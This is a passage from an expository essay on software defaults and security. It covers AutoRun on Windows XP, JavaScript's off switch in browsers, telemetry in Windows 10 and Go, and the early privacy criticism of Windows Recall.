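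Windows 7 had the safer default when it went on sale in October 2009, but most XP users had to wait about sixteen more months. Panda Security wrote that some might consider this a business decision, to keep XP less secure and so sell more copies of Windows 7. It made a similar suggestion about 2008, when Microsoft automatically repaired the setting for turning AutoRun off on Vista but not on XP. Panda pointed to the timing, XP being by far the most widely used version, and the fix being technically simple.

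Microsoft gave a different explanation for the delay. Its *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011) reported that infections per scanned computer had fallen by 59% on XP and 74% on Vista since 2010. The Register then asked why the company had not acted years earlier. Jerry Bryant of Microsoft replied that moving the industry to newer technology had taken a lot of work, and that Microsoft had waited until the industry agreed. Shostack had likewise written in February that partners had raised concerns about the change, and that Microsoft did not want to shut off a useful feature "without a conversation".

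Neither Panda nor the other critics produced direct evidence of a sales motive, such as an internal document or a statement from someone involved. Some facts also fit the theory badly. Microsoft promised the XP update in the same announcement as the Windows 7 change, and released it for free about two months before Windows 7 went on sale. The concerns of device makers are better documented, although mostly by Microsoft itself. They explain why the company hesitated to force the change on everyone, but not why it kept the update out of Windows Update until 2011 instead of listing it there as optional. Panda thought the real reasons might never come out.

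## JavaScript in web browsers, 1995 to 2026

JavaScript has run by default in mainstream browsers since Netscape introduced it in 1995, and no major browser maker has reversed that default for ordinary users. Instead, browser makers added a setting to turn JavaScript off, which Mozilla later removed from Firefox's settings window, and gradually restricted what scripts could do.

### Code that comes with the page

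Websites put JavaScript code in their pages, and the browser runs it as each page loads. A script can check a form before the user submits it, fetch new messages without reloading the page, or run a map or spreadsheet program.

Netscape, then the leading browser company, originally wanted JavaScript to be so easy that anyone could write a few lines of it directly in a page. Brendan Eich built the first version in ten days in May 1995, as Wirfs-Brock and Eich (2020) recount in *JavaScript*. Before its release, he guessed that people would mostly use it to make pages "a little smarter and more live". Many people at Netscape and its partner Sun asked why browsers needed it when they were also getting Java, Sun's language for larger programs. Supporters pointed to Microsoft, which sold one language to professional programmers and a simpler one, Visual Basic, to amateurs, and had built a version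 of Visual Basic, called VBA, into Office for writing macros.

An attacker needs less help from the victim with JavaScript than with a macro, because the victim only has to visit a page, with no file to open and nothing to enable. The page may also include scripts from advertisers and other companies, so the user can't easily tell whose code is running. The user's safety depends on what the browser lets a script reach, and a browser often has the user's email and bank account open at the same time.

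### The first off switch

Netscape 2.0, the first full release of a browser with JavaScript, had no setting to turn it off. NASA's computer security team warned about this on 11 March 1996, and Stikvoort (1996) of the Dutch response team CERT-NL passed on the warning in *Netscape 2.0 Security Risks*. Demonstration scripts could collect the user's email address, read the browsing history, and list the files on the computer's disks. Another script opened empty windows until the computer ran out of resources. The IEEE, the engineers' association, added in a brief that a script could follow the user from page to page during a session and send the pages' addresses to somebody else.

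NASA advised people not to visit untrusted sites with Netscape 2.0, and to go back to version 1.1 or use another browser. For people who had to keep using 2.0, it shared a program by Larry Schwimmer of Stanford University that blanked out the word "script" and related terms in the browser's program file. The program disabled most of JavaScript and sometimes crashed the browser.

Netscape released version 2.01, which had a setting to disable JavaScript, on 14 March, according to a mailing list message by its employee Weinstein (1996). Turning JavaScript off could already break some sites. The day before, Jenson (1996) had complained to the same list from a NASA address that Netscape's home page was blank without JavaScript, which made it hard to find out when the version with the off switch was coming. TidBITS's *Netscape Posts Two Updates* noted that such sites might still load properly in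 browsers that had never supported JavaScript.

Netscape had been fixing security holes one at a time and could not know when it had found them all. Nielsen's *The Birth of “Disable JavaScript”* attributes the off switch to exasperation with this process. It draws on an early JavaScript handbook that called each restriction a "hobble" and the off switch the ultimate hobble.

In version 2.0.2, Netscape introduced a more lasting solution by stopping scripts from reading the contents of any window whose page came from a different web server. This became the same-origin policy, which every browser now enforces. A script on a recipe site can read and change the recipe page, but it cannot read the webmail open in another tab. The rule removed a class of security holes while leaving JavaScript on, so it is an early example of containment.

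### The advice of 2000

On 2 February 2000, CERT/CC and several American government security teams warned of a way around the same-origin policy (CERT/CC, 2000). Many sites repeat back what a visitor has typed, for example in a message that a search found nothing. An attacker could write a link to such a site with a script in place of the search term. When somebody clicked the link, the site put the script into its reply, and the browser ran it as the site's own code. The script could read what the victim typed into that site's forms and send it to the attacker. Programmers still call this cross-site scripting.

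CERT/CC noted that most browsers came with scripting switched on, and advised users who needed the lowest possible risk to turn it off, though it acknowledged that many would lose functions that mattered to them. It suggested that users unwilling to do this type addresses by hand instead of following links from untrusted places, but said this was no real substitute for turning scripting off. Only website developers could fix the problem fully, by checking what their pages repeated back. Nobody had yet reported an attack.

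Following the advice took some effort. CERT/CC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Malicious Web Scripts Redirected by Web Sites* (2000) lists seventeen steps for Internet Explorer 5, some of them for related settings. Netscape had an "Enable JavaScript" checkbox. The advice also alarmed businesses, and InternetNews' *CERT Issues Advisory about Malicious HTML Tags* called it "a scary one" for commercial sites.

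Browser makers kept scripting on by default. There is no count of how many people followed CERT/CC's advice to disable it, but Spool's survey of Word users suggests that few did. CERT/CC was also wrong about which technology would be harder to defend. It said Java carried a different kind of risk because it had a robust security mechanism, and left readers to decide whether to disable it. Browser makers later dropped Java and kept JavaScript.

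### Firefox 23 and the missing checkbox

Around 1999, while Mozilla was building the successor to Netscape's browser, a developer added a setting called javascript.enabled, which Mozilla tracked among its security tasks. Firefox inherited the setting and displayed it as a checkbox. In 2013 Alex Limi, a product design strategist at Mozilla, filed a request titled *Remove "Enable JavaScript" checkbox from Prefs*. He argued that anyone who unticked the box would find Firefox unusable on many sites, and that Mozilla should not ship such an option to hundreds of millions of people. Firefox 23 shipped without the checkbox that August.

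Limi, in *Checkboxes that kill your product*, made the case at more length. Firefox had gathered options over the years because a new feature often got a checkbox to turn it off, or because its developers could not agree on a default. The argument about JavaScript has four steps:

1. Many sites fail without JavaScript, in ways that make Firefox itself look broken.
2. Some people turn it off without understanding what they have done, and even 1% of several hundred million users is a lot of people.
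3. People with a good reason to turn it off can use an add-on or about:config, the advanced settings page.
4. So the checkbox does more harm than good in the ordinary settings.

The claim that sites fail without JavaScript had the best support. Limi's example was a travel site where nobody could book a trip without it. *Say “Yes” to JavaScript* (Ronacher, 2013) described a more serious failure. A shop's pages may work without scripts while its payment company's pages need them, so the purchase gets stuck partway through, which the customer had no way to predict. Ronacher, a web developer, also welcomed the change because developers could now assume that JavaScript was running, which benefits them rather than the people who had turned it off.

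One critic objected that turning JavaScript off affected websites and not Firefox, which is technically right, but most users can't tell a broken site from a broken browser. Limi illustrated the problem with another Firefox option, which turned off the encryption that secure sites need. Users then saw an error message with instructions to contact the website's owners and no mention that they could turn the encryption back on.

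Limi had no figure for how many people had disabled JavaScript by accident. The nearest number in the essay, that 1.6% of users might have turned off encryption support, concerns a different setting. Confusion with Java is one plausible cause. In January 2013 the US government advised people to disable Java in their browsers. According to Creative Bloq's *Firefox 23 to hide ‘Disable JavaScript’ option*, commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News said that people had read news stories about Java's flaws and turned off JavaScript by mistake.

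Gavin Sharp, a Mozilla developer who worked on the change, doubted that this group was large. In *open a tab for users upgrading to Firefox 23*, he reasoned that their browser would have been mostly unusable and that they had probably switched to another one. If so, Limi was right that Mozilla lost users because of the checkbox, but most people still running Firefox with JavaScript off had turned it off on purpose.

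The remaining ways to turn JavaScript off suited experts. NoScript, an add-on that blocks scripts until the user allows them site by site, gave much finer control than the old checkbox. In the forum thread *Is this the end of NoScript?*, TadpoleToo asked whether the add-on would still work. Its author, Giorgio Maone, replied that Mozilla had removed only the checkbox and kept the underlying ability to block scripts. He expected NoScript to stand out more as a result.

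The switch for turning off JavaScript had become hard to find. In *Firefox v23*, a complaint that Mozilla closed as invalid, javascript.is.spyware wrote that users had to know the about:config page existed, get past a warning, know what to search for, and change the right entry among hundreds. The complainant also found it contradictory to warn that the settings page was dangerous when, in their view, the danger was leaving JavaScript on.

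Gijs Kruitbosch, who wrote the change, answered that Mozilla had only made the choice less visible, and that anyone making an informed choice to turn JavaScript off was by definition technically advanced. His answer leaves out people who follow expert advice without being experts. CERT/CC wrote its instructions for these people in 2000, and in Netscape it only had to tell them to untick a box.

Mozilla also removed finer controls that went with the checkbox. These let users stop scripts from moving or resizing windows, bringing windows in front of others, and replacing the right-click menu. One developer had used the last option to stop YouTube from showing its own menu. These options limited scripts without breaking many sites, so Limi's argument was much weaker for them. Users could still change these settings in about:config.

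### The reset

Mozilla's developers disagreed about turning JavaScript back on for people who had already unticked the box. Sharp argued that if it stayed off, people who wanted it on could no longer find the control. Those who had turned it off deliberately, he said, could do so again in about:config. Dão Gottwald replied that resetting several settings at once would upset users needlessly, and that Mozilla should judge each one separately.

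Sharp put the users least able to help themselves first, but Mozilla also needed to tell people who had disabled JavaScript for safety, who would otherwise keep browsing in the belief that it was still off. Mozilla planned to open a tab after the update, explaining the change to anyone whose setting it had reset. Sharp wrote the code, but the explanatory page was not ready in time. A release manager dropped the plan because they expected very few people to be affected, although another participant pointed out that Mozilla was still changing the setting without telling those users. The only official notice was in the release notes.

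Mozilla's reasons for these two decisions are hard to reconcile. It removed the JavaScript checkbox partly because even a small share of its users was a large number of people, but it did not notify users of the reset because few were affected. Duncan Bayne, a commenter who did not mind where the switch was, called the silent reset a serious bug.

In the same version of Firefox, Mozilla turned on mixed content blocking, which stops an encrypted page from loading scripts over an unencrypted connection, where somebody on the same network could alter them.

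### Limits on what scripts can do

A commenter in the dispute over Firefox 23 argued that JavaScript was "very well regulated by Firefox", so anyone who did not trust JavaScript should not trust Firefox either. Another replied with a link to news of an attack that used JavaScript to identify people using Tor Browser, a version of Firefox designed for anonymity. The second commenter also suspected, without offering evidence, that the US government had pressed Mozilla to make the change. The attack was real, but it worked only on out-of-date versions with JavaScript turned on.

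The same-origin policy offers no protection against a browser flaw of this kind, because the attacker can take over the program that enforces the policy and then reach whatever the user's account can reach. A browser sandbox limits the damage. Google's Chrome, released in 2008, ran web pages in separate processes that the operating system kept away from the user's files, so an attacker who took over a page needed a second flaw to get out. Mozilla hid Firefox's off switch for JavaScript in 2013 but didn't add such a sandbox for web pages until several years later.

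Site isolation divides the browser further by giving each website its own process. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in processors that could let a script read data held in the same process, including data from another site. Chrome turned on site isolation for nearly all desktop users later that year, and Firefox followed in 2021. Site isolation uses more memory, but most websites work as before.

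In the early 2000s, browsers also began to block windows that a script opened without a click from the user, because advertisers had used these pop-ups to cover people's screens. Internet Explorer got its pop-up blocker in 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, the same update that extended AutoRun entries to USB drives. The browser showed a notice when it blocked a window, and the user could allow it, since some bank and shop websites still needed pop-ups.

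Plug-ins were a harder problem because they had their own flaws and largely escaped the browser's limits on scripts. Java and Adobe's Flash, which played most video and games on the web, were separate programs that the browser started inside a page. Browser makers restricted them in stages. From the end of 2013, Firefox ran Java only after a click, and Chrome stopped supporting it in 2015. Chrome and Firefox first required a click to run Flash, then blocked it by default, and removed it after Adobe ended support in December 2020. By then JavaScript and newer browser features could do most of what plug-ins had done, so blocking plug-ins broke fewer sites, whereas nothing comparable has replaced JavaScript.

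### Where scripting is restricted

Microsoft did turn scripting off by default in one product, Windows Server 2003. Its version of Internet Explorer blocked scripts on internet sites unless an administrator added the site to a trusted list. Servers run company websites and databases, so an infection can do more harm there than on a personal computer. Blocking scripts also interrupts much less work, because people rarely need to browse the web on a server.

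The Tor Project leaves JavaScript on by default in Tor Browser, even though some of its users have much to lose. It reasons that too many sites fail without scripts and that most people would stop using the browser. Users can choose the "Safer" level, which disables JavaScript on unencrypted sites, or "Safest", which disables it on all sites.

The "Safer" level also turns off the just-in-time compiler on sites where scripts still run. The compiler translates JavaScript into the processor's own instructions while the page is running. This makes heavy pages much faster, but the compiler is so complicated that it contains many of the flaws attackers exploit. Most pages still work without it, but more slowly. Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022 for people at risk from targeted spyware, also disables the compiler, except on sites the user has exempted. Microsoft's Edge has a security setting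 that can turn it off on sites the user rarely visits, and Chrome has a switch for its own optimising compiler.

### Google Search and the position in 2026

By 2025 websites as well as browsers were enforcing the default of leaving JavaScript on. That January Google began to require JavaScript for its search engine, as Daring Fireball's *Google Search, More Machine Now Than Man, Begins Requiring JavaScript* (2025) noted, citing TechCrunch. Anyone who tries to search without it gets a page headed *Turn on JavaScript to keep searching*. A Google spokesperson told TechCrunch that the requirement would help protect the service from bots and spam. TechCrunch suggested that Google may also have wanted to obstruct other companies' tools for analysing its results.

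Google told TechCrunch that fewer than 0.1% of searches came from people who disabled JavaScript. At about 8.5 billion searches a day, that could be up to 8.5 million searches. The figure does not measure the number of people, since one person may search dozens of times a day. Google also told MediaPost that results such as sport, weather and share prices did not work properly without scripts.

heise online's *Google search only works with Javascript* reports that Google search would not open in Firefox, Chromium and Vivaldi with JavaScript turned off, but worked in Lynx and w3m, text-only browsers that generally do not support JavaScript. TidBITS had described the same pattern on Netscape's website in 1996.

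According to Google's instructions for turning JavaScript back on, Chrome, Edge and Safari have a switch in their ordinary settings, and Edge labels the "on" position as recommended. Chrome can also allow JavaScript for a single site, such as google.com. Firefox users still have to go through about:config, where they once clicked a button promising to be careful and now click one that reads "Accept the Risk and Continue". Google may also block account sign-ins from a browser with JavaScript off, and its *Sign in with a supported browser* presents the block as a way to protect the account.

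## Telemetry in operating systems and developer tools

Telemetry is data about a program's use or condition that the program sends back to its maker. Macros, AutoRun and JavaScript are dangerous because outsiders abuse them, and the software's maker usually wants to stop that abuse as much as its customers do. With telemetry, the maker receives the data, so harm can occur without a break-in or anything antivirus software would flag. The harm depends on what the data reveals, what the maker does with it and who else obtains it later. The maker also chooses the default and benefits when telemetry is on.

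Software makers want telemetry because they can't learn the same things by asking users. People report crashes, but few report a feature that is slightly slow or occasionally wrong. The developers of Google's Go programming language, for example, had added checks to one of their tools for conditions they believed impossible, and rarely saw one fail in their own tests. The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* reports that many of these conditions turned up once some users began to send telemetry, often with enough detail for the developers to find bugs that most users would never have reported.

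### Windows 10 at launch

Earlier versions of Windows had a voluntary Customer Experience Improvement Program, through which people sent Microsoft data about how they used the system. In Windows 10, released in July 2015, Microsoft built data collection into the operating system. Microsoft offered Windows 10 as a free upgrade, and hundreds of millions of people installed it.

People installing Windows 10 reached a screen titled "Get going fast", according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Microsoft to obtain opt-in consent, enhance transparency for Windows 10 privacy settings* (2018). It had a prominent blue button for "Express settings" and, in small type in the opposite corner, a link to customise the settings. Choosing Express turned on everything Microsoft had listed, including an advertising ID, a number that lets apps track a person's activity across apps. People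 who chose to customise got three screens of switches, all already on.

The Home and Pro editions of Windows had three levels of telemetry, Basic, Enhanced and Full, and the default was Full. During installation, one switch controlled whether Windows sent "full error and diagnostic information" to Microsoft. Turning it off only lowered the level to Enhanced, which the screen did not explain. To choose Basic, the user had to finish the installation and then change the level in the Settings app.

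Home users of Windows 10 could not set telemetry below Basic. The data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony notes in LfD Niedersachsen's *Windows 10 Enterprise Telemetrie-Prüfung mit simulierter Nutzerinteraktion* that the lowest level, Security, could not be selected in Home or Pro. In *SiSyPHuS Win10*, Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) counted the Windows components that fed the telemetry service at each level: 422 at Full, 418 at Enhanced, 410 at Basic and 4 at Security. Switching from Full to Basic therefore stopped only 12 of the 422 components from feeding the service.

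The number of sources is a poor guide to the amount of data, since some sources may send far more than others. The Full telemetry level did collect much more than Basic. By 2017 it covered browsing history, search terms, typing, handwriting, and the contents of memory after a crash, which could include part of the document the user had open.

### What the regulators found

The French data protection authority, the CNIL, acted first. After press reports and letters from political parties, it tested Windows 10 seven times between April and June 2016, and on 30 June it gave Microsoft three months to comply with French law. *Windows 10 CNIL issues Microsoft with formal notice*, a summary by the law firm CMS, reports six violations. CIO's *Windows 10 personal data collection is excessive, French privacy watchdog warns* reported that the CNIL wanted better privacy to be the default instead of something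 users had to search for.

The CNIL also objected to Basic, the minimum level. Microsoft described the Basic data as vital to the operation of Windows, but the CNIL found that most of it was not directly necessary, according to Hunton's *CNIL serves formal notice to Microsoft*. Microsoft then cut the volume of data it collected at Basic by nearly half. It also changed the installation so that users could not finish without choosing whether to have an advertising ID. The CNIL closed the case in June 2017, in a notice reproduced in Jacob's *Windows 10* (2017). Windows kept working with about half the data, so Microsoft had counted too much of it as vital. Home users still could not turn telemetry off.

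Microsoft's Creators Update, released in April 2017, replaced the choice between Express and customised settings with a single page for all users. The page showed five settings, all on by default, with telemetry at Full and a button marked "Accept". It was easier to understand than the 2015 version, but its defaults were just as permissive.

In October 2017 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that Windows 10 Home and Pro, which ran on more than four million devices in the Netherlands, broke Dutch law. Microsoft had not told people clearly what data it collected and why, so they could not validly consent. According to Privacy International's *Dutch DPA*, the authority also held that leaving the default settings unchanged during installation does not count as consent. Spool's survey of Word users suggests that most people keep defaults. If so, under this ruling an opt-out setting can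 collect data from nearly everyone without the consent of most of them.

The authority also accused Microsoft of overriding users' earlier choices. According to Softpedia's *Microsoft's OS follows about every step you take*, the Creators Update moved computers from Basic telemetry back to Full unless the user changed the setting again. In 2013, Mozilla had similarly turned JavaScript back on for people who had switched it off.

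Even the investigators struggled to see what Windows was sending, because they had to use an internal Microsoft tool that was available for a limited time and missed data sent during installation and start-up. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 10 Runs Afoul of Dutch Privacy Regulations* (2017) reported that they still found data Microsoft had not documented, including which news articles people read. Microsoft disputed the accuracy of some findings, but Redmond Channel Partner thought the rebuttal mostly confirmed them, since Microsoft agreed that pressing "Accept" let it collect browsing behaviour from Edge.

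The Canadian case began with a man who took the Express settings, later found them hard to change, and went back to Windows 8.1. Microsoft told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its defaults reflected what the average user had come to expect from a modern operating system. The office also judged defaults by what users would reasonably expect, and it went through the five settings one by one:

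- Location could start on, because each app from Microsoft's store still had to ask before using it.
- The advertising ID could start on, because a random number is not sensitive in itself and phones commonly had one.
- Telemetry had to start at Basic. People usually pay for Windows and need it for everything else they do on the computer, so they would expect it to collect only what it needs to work, and Microsoft itself described Basic in those terms.
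- Suggestions based on telemetry could start on if telemetry was at Basic and Microsoft had written safeguards for sensitive data.
- Cloud speech recognition had to start off, because spoken instructions can include medical appointments and private messages.

The office noted that Microsoft could still persuade people to move from Basic to Full. It also found that if a user accepted Cortana, the Windows voice assistant, and then turned speech recognition off, Windows left it on. Microsoft confirmed the fault and promised to delete the recordings of affected Canadians who had not agreed to their use.

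### One version of Windows, two sets of defaults

In spring 2018 Microsoft gave users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland a different Windows setup process. The privacy settings, now seven, each appeared on a separate page with neither answer selected, and users had to pick one to continue. In Canada the same version of Windows showed those seven settings already on, with telemetry at Full. Microsoft promised the Canadian regulator that, by the end of 2018, people who selected Canada as their region during installation would get the European pages.

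An installation page with nothing preselected has no default in the ordinary sense. Everyone answers it once, like a permission prompt, so the software maker can no longer count on people leaving the setting alone. However, users cannot postpone the questions, and they may not give much thought to seven in a row.

The timing suggests that Microsoft changed the European pages because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. (Switzerland is outside the GDPR, but its own regulator had also raised concerns about Windows 10.) Article 25 of the GDPR requires any organisation that decides how to use personal data to ensure that, by default, it processes only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can see it. Under the GDPR,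 an organisation that relies on consent also cannot treat silence or a pre-ticked box as consent, a conclusion the Dutch authority had already reached under the older national law.

Article 25 of the GDPR allows telemetry to be on by default if it collects only the data a company needs for a purpose it has a legal basis to pursue. What the company can collect therefore depends largely on how it describes that purpose. Almost any record of what people do would help to "improve our products", whereas keeping Windows up to date takes far less data. A regulator has to decide whether the stated purpose is specific enough. The GDPR covers only personal data, so Article 25 does not apply if the company collects nothing that relates to an identifiable person.

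The Dutch authority tested Microsoft's changes and found that the company had kept its promises. IT Pro's *Dutch data regulator warns Windows 10 still breaches user privacy* quotes the authority as calling the results "concrete improvements". But the same test showed that Windows was collecting other data remotely. Reuters' *Dutch regulator sees potential privacy breach in Microsoft Windows* (2019) reported that the authority passed this to its Irish counterpart because Microsoft has a headquarters in Ireland.

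Windows 11 still has two main levels, which Microsoft now calls required and optional diagnostic data. Administrators of the Enterprise and Education editions can turn off both with a managed setting. Regulators won a clearer question about data collection and a smaller set of required data, but Home and Pro users everywhere can still refuse only the optional data.

### Go's proposal of February 2023

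Go's maintainers tried to design telemetry that nobody would mind having on. On 8 February 2023 Russ Cox, who led the Go project at Google, proposed adding it to the Go toolchain, which includes the compiler and other programs developers use to build software. The telemetry would not affect the software they built.

Cox (2023), in *The Design of Transparent Telemetry*, described a system in which each Go tool would keep running totals on the developer's own disk, such as how often it redid work instead of reusing earlier results. At the end of each week, a program would draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number was 0.1 or higher, the program would stop. Otherwise, it would download a public list of the totals the Go team wanted, each with its own sampling rate, and report those whose rate was at least as high as the number drawn. For example, with a draw of 0.05, it would report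 a total with a rate of 0.1 but not one with a rate of 0.01.

The reports would contain no user or machine ID, and no text that the server didn't already have. The Go team would publish all of them. Nothing would leave the computer for at least a week after installation, so people would have time to opt out. Cox contrasted this with Microsoft's .NET programming tools, which reported full file paths and left it to developers to avoid folder names that revealed personal information.

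Cox gave three reasons for having Go telemetry on by default. Most people never change a default, so an opt-in system would collect data mainly from experts. Software makers often use an opt-in checkbox as an excuse to collect far more than they need. And the Go team needed only a fixed number of reports, so the more machines took part, the less often each one would have to send anything. In the mailing list discussion *Go and telemetry*, Cox (2023) added that for a default to be good, the vast majority of users should see no reason to opt out after he had spent half an hour explaining the system to them. He admitted that a developer who left telemetry on would mostly be helping other people.

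### The objections

Cox's public GitHub discussion, *telemetry in the Go toolchain*, drew 506 comments before he locked it on 10 February. Many commenters did not engage with the design, and some objected simply because Go comes from Google. Others made arguments that did not depend on distrust of Google. One wrote that what people do on their own computers is none of the Go team's business until they choose to make it so. Collecting less data cannot answer that objection, because it is about who makes the decision.

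Another commenter trusted the current Go team but worried that the team could change what it collected. The commenter noted that users who had telemetry on would have to keep following a policy unrelated to their work, and that future maintainers might care less about privacy. In *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* (2023) Cox replied that this slippery slope did not exist. He argued that, whether or not Go already had modest telemetry, adding the intrusive kind would require somebody to change the public source code, get the change approved and wait for the next release. That is true of new measurements, but under Cox's design the Go team could edit the list on the server to start collecting a total that the tools already kept, with no new release. The list would be public and reviewed, which reduces the risk, but users would have to rely on somebody watching it.

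In *Go and telemetry*, U Cirello, a professional user of Go, said that compliance staff want to know that data cannot leave the company, and that an opt-out setting fails if one employee forgets to opt out. Cirello also doubted that the system could comply with the GDPR. Rui Craveiro answered that the GDPR does not apply where there is no personal data, though he called the IP addresses that the server would see a grey area. Cox planned not to record those addresses with the reports.

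### The change to opt-in

On 24 February, sixteen days after the proposal, Cox announced that the system would be opt-in. *Opting In to Transparent Telemetry* gives several reasons. Some people had said that this was the first telemetry they would choose to turn on, but that they would turn it off if it were on by default. Outsiders who knew that only one company used an obscure configuration might be able to identify its reports in the published data. Cox also worried that less careful projects would cite Go to justify their own opt-out systems.

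Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer, disagreed in *Go and telemetry* with making Go's telemetry opt-in. He thought critics had shouted the project into a much less useful and slightly more invasive design. He did not know how to explain why Go left such a safe design switched off. In his field, he wrote, users delegate decisions to experts, and the experts should not hand the hard ones back to them.

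Cox replied that individual users should decide whether to take part in data collection, even if the system is perfectly safe. In early February he had argued that a default is right if informed users would agree with it, but by March he held that they should be asked anyway. He said that the shouting had little influence and that quiet comments and private emails from long-time contributors had much more, a claim outsiders cannot check.

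### How many reports are enough

Suppose the Go team wants to know what share of Go installations run on Windows. It picks n installations at random and finds that a share p of them do. At 99% confidence, the margin of error is 2.57583 × √(p(1 − p)/n). This is largest when p is one half, so it is safest to assume that value when choosing n. For a margin of one percentage point, n has to be (2.57583 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01)², or 16,588 after rounding up. Cox's *The Magic of Sampling, and its Limitations* (2023) gives the same figure. Wider margins need far fewer reports, with 4,147 for two points and 664 for five.

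The total number of installations does not appear in the formula. As long as the sample is random, about 16,600 reports give the same precision for a hundred thousand installations as for a billion. (If the sample makes up a large part of the total, the estimate is slightly better than the formula suggests.)

The fixed number also explains how opting in costs the people who do it. Cox rounds it to 16,000 reports a week:

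| Installations taking part | Chance that each reports in a given week | Average time between its reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.6% | More than a year |
| 100,000 | 16% | About six weeks |
| 30,000 | 53% | About two weeks |

Cox thought a million participants plausible with telemetry on by default, and said he would be happy with 100,000 volunteers. Each volunteer would then report ten times as often as under the original plan. This is what Valsorda meant by "more invasive", although each report would reveal no more.

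The arithmetic also weakens the case for collecting Full telemetry from every Windows computer. If Microsoft only wants to know what share of people use a feature, a few tens of thousands of random reports are enough. The case is stronger for rare faults. A bug that affects one machine in 100,000 would probably not appear in 16,588 reports, but it may affect thousands of customers at a company with hundreds of millions.

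### Why more volunteers do not remove the bias

The formula works only if every installation is equally likely to be in the sample, which is not the case when people volunteer. Suppose that 20% of Go installations run on Windows, and that 2% of their owners opt in, compared with 6% of everyone else. Out of every 1,000 installations, 4 of the 200 on Windows will report, and 48 of the other 800. Windows will then account for 4 of the 52 reports, or about 8%. With 16,588 reports, the team's estimate would be within a point of that wrong figure, and a million reports would bring it closer to 8% rather than to the true 20%.

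The team can correct for a skewed sample if it knows how skewed it is. *The Magic of Sampling, and its Limitations* uses the example of ten bags of sweets, nine with 500 sweets each and one with 37. Someone who repeatedly picks a bag at random and then a sweet from it will draw too many from the small bag, but can correct the estimate by giving those sweets less weight. In his formal proposal for opt-in telemetry, Cox suggested the same remedy for Go, comparing the volunteers with developer surveys and reweighting them as pollsters do. This works only for traits measured by the surveys, which also depend on volunteers, and only if, say, the Windows users who opt in resemble those who don't.

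An opt-out system would also have been biased, though probably less so. Some Linux distributions would have switched telemetry off for all their users, and the one-week wait would have excluded the temporary machines that many companies use to build software.

The Go team accepted the opt-in proposal in April 2023 and released the first version that October in gopls, a program that gives code editors information about Go code. About 100 people turned it on, and almost none of their data came from Windows, according to the Go Blog. Cox had earlier defended small samples by arguing that if 10,000 visible systems all work, a problem affecting 5% of all systems is extremely unlikely. That holds for a random sample, but a fault that occurred only on Windows could have affected far more than 5% of systems and still gone unseen among these volunteers.

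The team then began showing a prompt to some Go programmers who use VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. By September 2024 the prompt had reached 5% of them, and about 1,800 participants were reporting each week. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but this sample now had too many VS Code users. The team planned to reduce the skew by showing the prompt in other editors.

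The opt-in system kept much of its value for fixing bugs, because a single report of an "impossible" condition proves that it happens, whoever sent it. Measuring what share of users did something was harder, so the system lost some of its value for decisions that depend on what people use.

Since Go 1.23, released in 2024, the toolchain has had three telemetry modes. By default, it stores usage counts on the developer's computer and uploads nothing. Microsoft also chose local storage for Recall's snapshots. A developer can run one command to turn on uploading or another to turn off local counting. The Go project's *Go Telemetry* page, which charts the week of 5 to 11 November 2026, still uses data only from people who have opted in.

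## Windows Recall, 2024 to 2026

Windows Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the user can later search for things they have seen. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024, and test versions switched it on during setup. On 7 June, 18 days later, Microsoft made it opt-in, before any customer had the feature. The Go project had taken about as long to drop its plan for opt-out telemetry. Unlike telemetry, Recall keeps its data on the computer and sends nothing to Microsoft, so the risk comes from anyone else who can reach the pictures there.

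### A searchable record of the screen

Microsoft calls each picture a snapshot. Software on the computer reads the words in it and stores them in a database. An AI model also turns snapshots into lists of numbers that represent their content, so the user can search by meaning. For example, a search for "red barn" could find a photo of a barn on a page that never used the word (GeekWire, 2026).

Recall works only on Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's name for computers with a chip for running AI models. These were due on sale on 18 June 2024. Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* presented Recall as a solution to the common frustration of knowing that you have seen something but not where. The company also needed a few concrete examples of what AI could do for a PC, according to Axios' *Microsoft promises AI will give PCs total recall* (2024), and it put Recall at the centre of the launch event.

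Microsoft had a practical reason to want Recall on from the start. The feature can only find things that appeared on the screen while it was running, so someone who turns it on after losing a web page can't use it to find that page. Users could pause Recall, delete snapshots and exclude apps and websites, but only if they knew about it. *Privacy of Windows Copilot+ Recall* (Tsai, 2024) collected reactions to the feature as they appeared, including a description of the setup screen in a test version. The screen had a box to tick that would open the Settings app afterwards, where the user could turn Recall off, but it had no button to refuse Recall.

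### Beaumont's finding

At the end of May, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont reported that Recall kept the text from its snapshots in an ordinary database file in the user's own folder. Any program that could open the file could read the text. Willison (2024), in *Stealing everything you've ever typed or viewed on your own Windows PC*, pointed out that malware could now target a single file containing a huge amount of valuable information.

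Microsoft had told journalists that a hacker could not extract Recall data remotely. Beaumont tested this with an infostealer, a common kind of malware that collects passwords and sends them to a criminal. Microsoft's security software detected the infostealer but took more than ten minutes to deal with it, and by then the infostealer had taken the Recall data.

The disk of a Copilot+ PC is normally encrypted, but Windows decrypts files for whoever is signed in and for the programs they run, including malware. Security Affairs quotes Beaumont as saying that this kind of encryption protects against someone stealing the laptop, which is not how criminal hackers work.

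Beaumont said a program could read the database without administrator rights. Zac Bowden, a journalist who covers Windows, thought it needed them, but that an attacker could easily get round the restriction. He also found the outrage somewhat overblown, since malware on a signed-in computer can already read the user's documents, photos and synchronised cloud folders, and few people worry about that.

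Bowden's comparison is fair for anything the user has saved. But Recall also kept things that people had deleted, or had seen on the screen and never saved, such as a password displayed by a password manager. The novelist Charlie Stross gave the example of an abusive partner, who could search a victim's computer without any malware for signs that the victim was looking for help. Companies worried that Recall could keep the contents of old email, which many of them delete so that they won't have to hand it over in a lawsuit.

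Recall might suit a manager who needs to find what they were doing on a subject a month ago, but Beaumont thought such people were a tiny part of the Windows user base. With Recall on by default, everyone else would have had the database too.

### The change of 7 June

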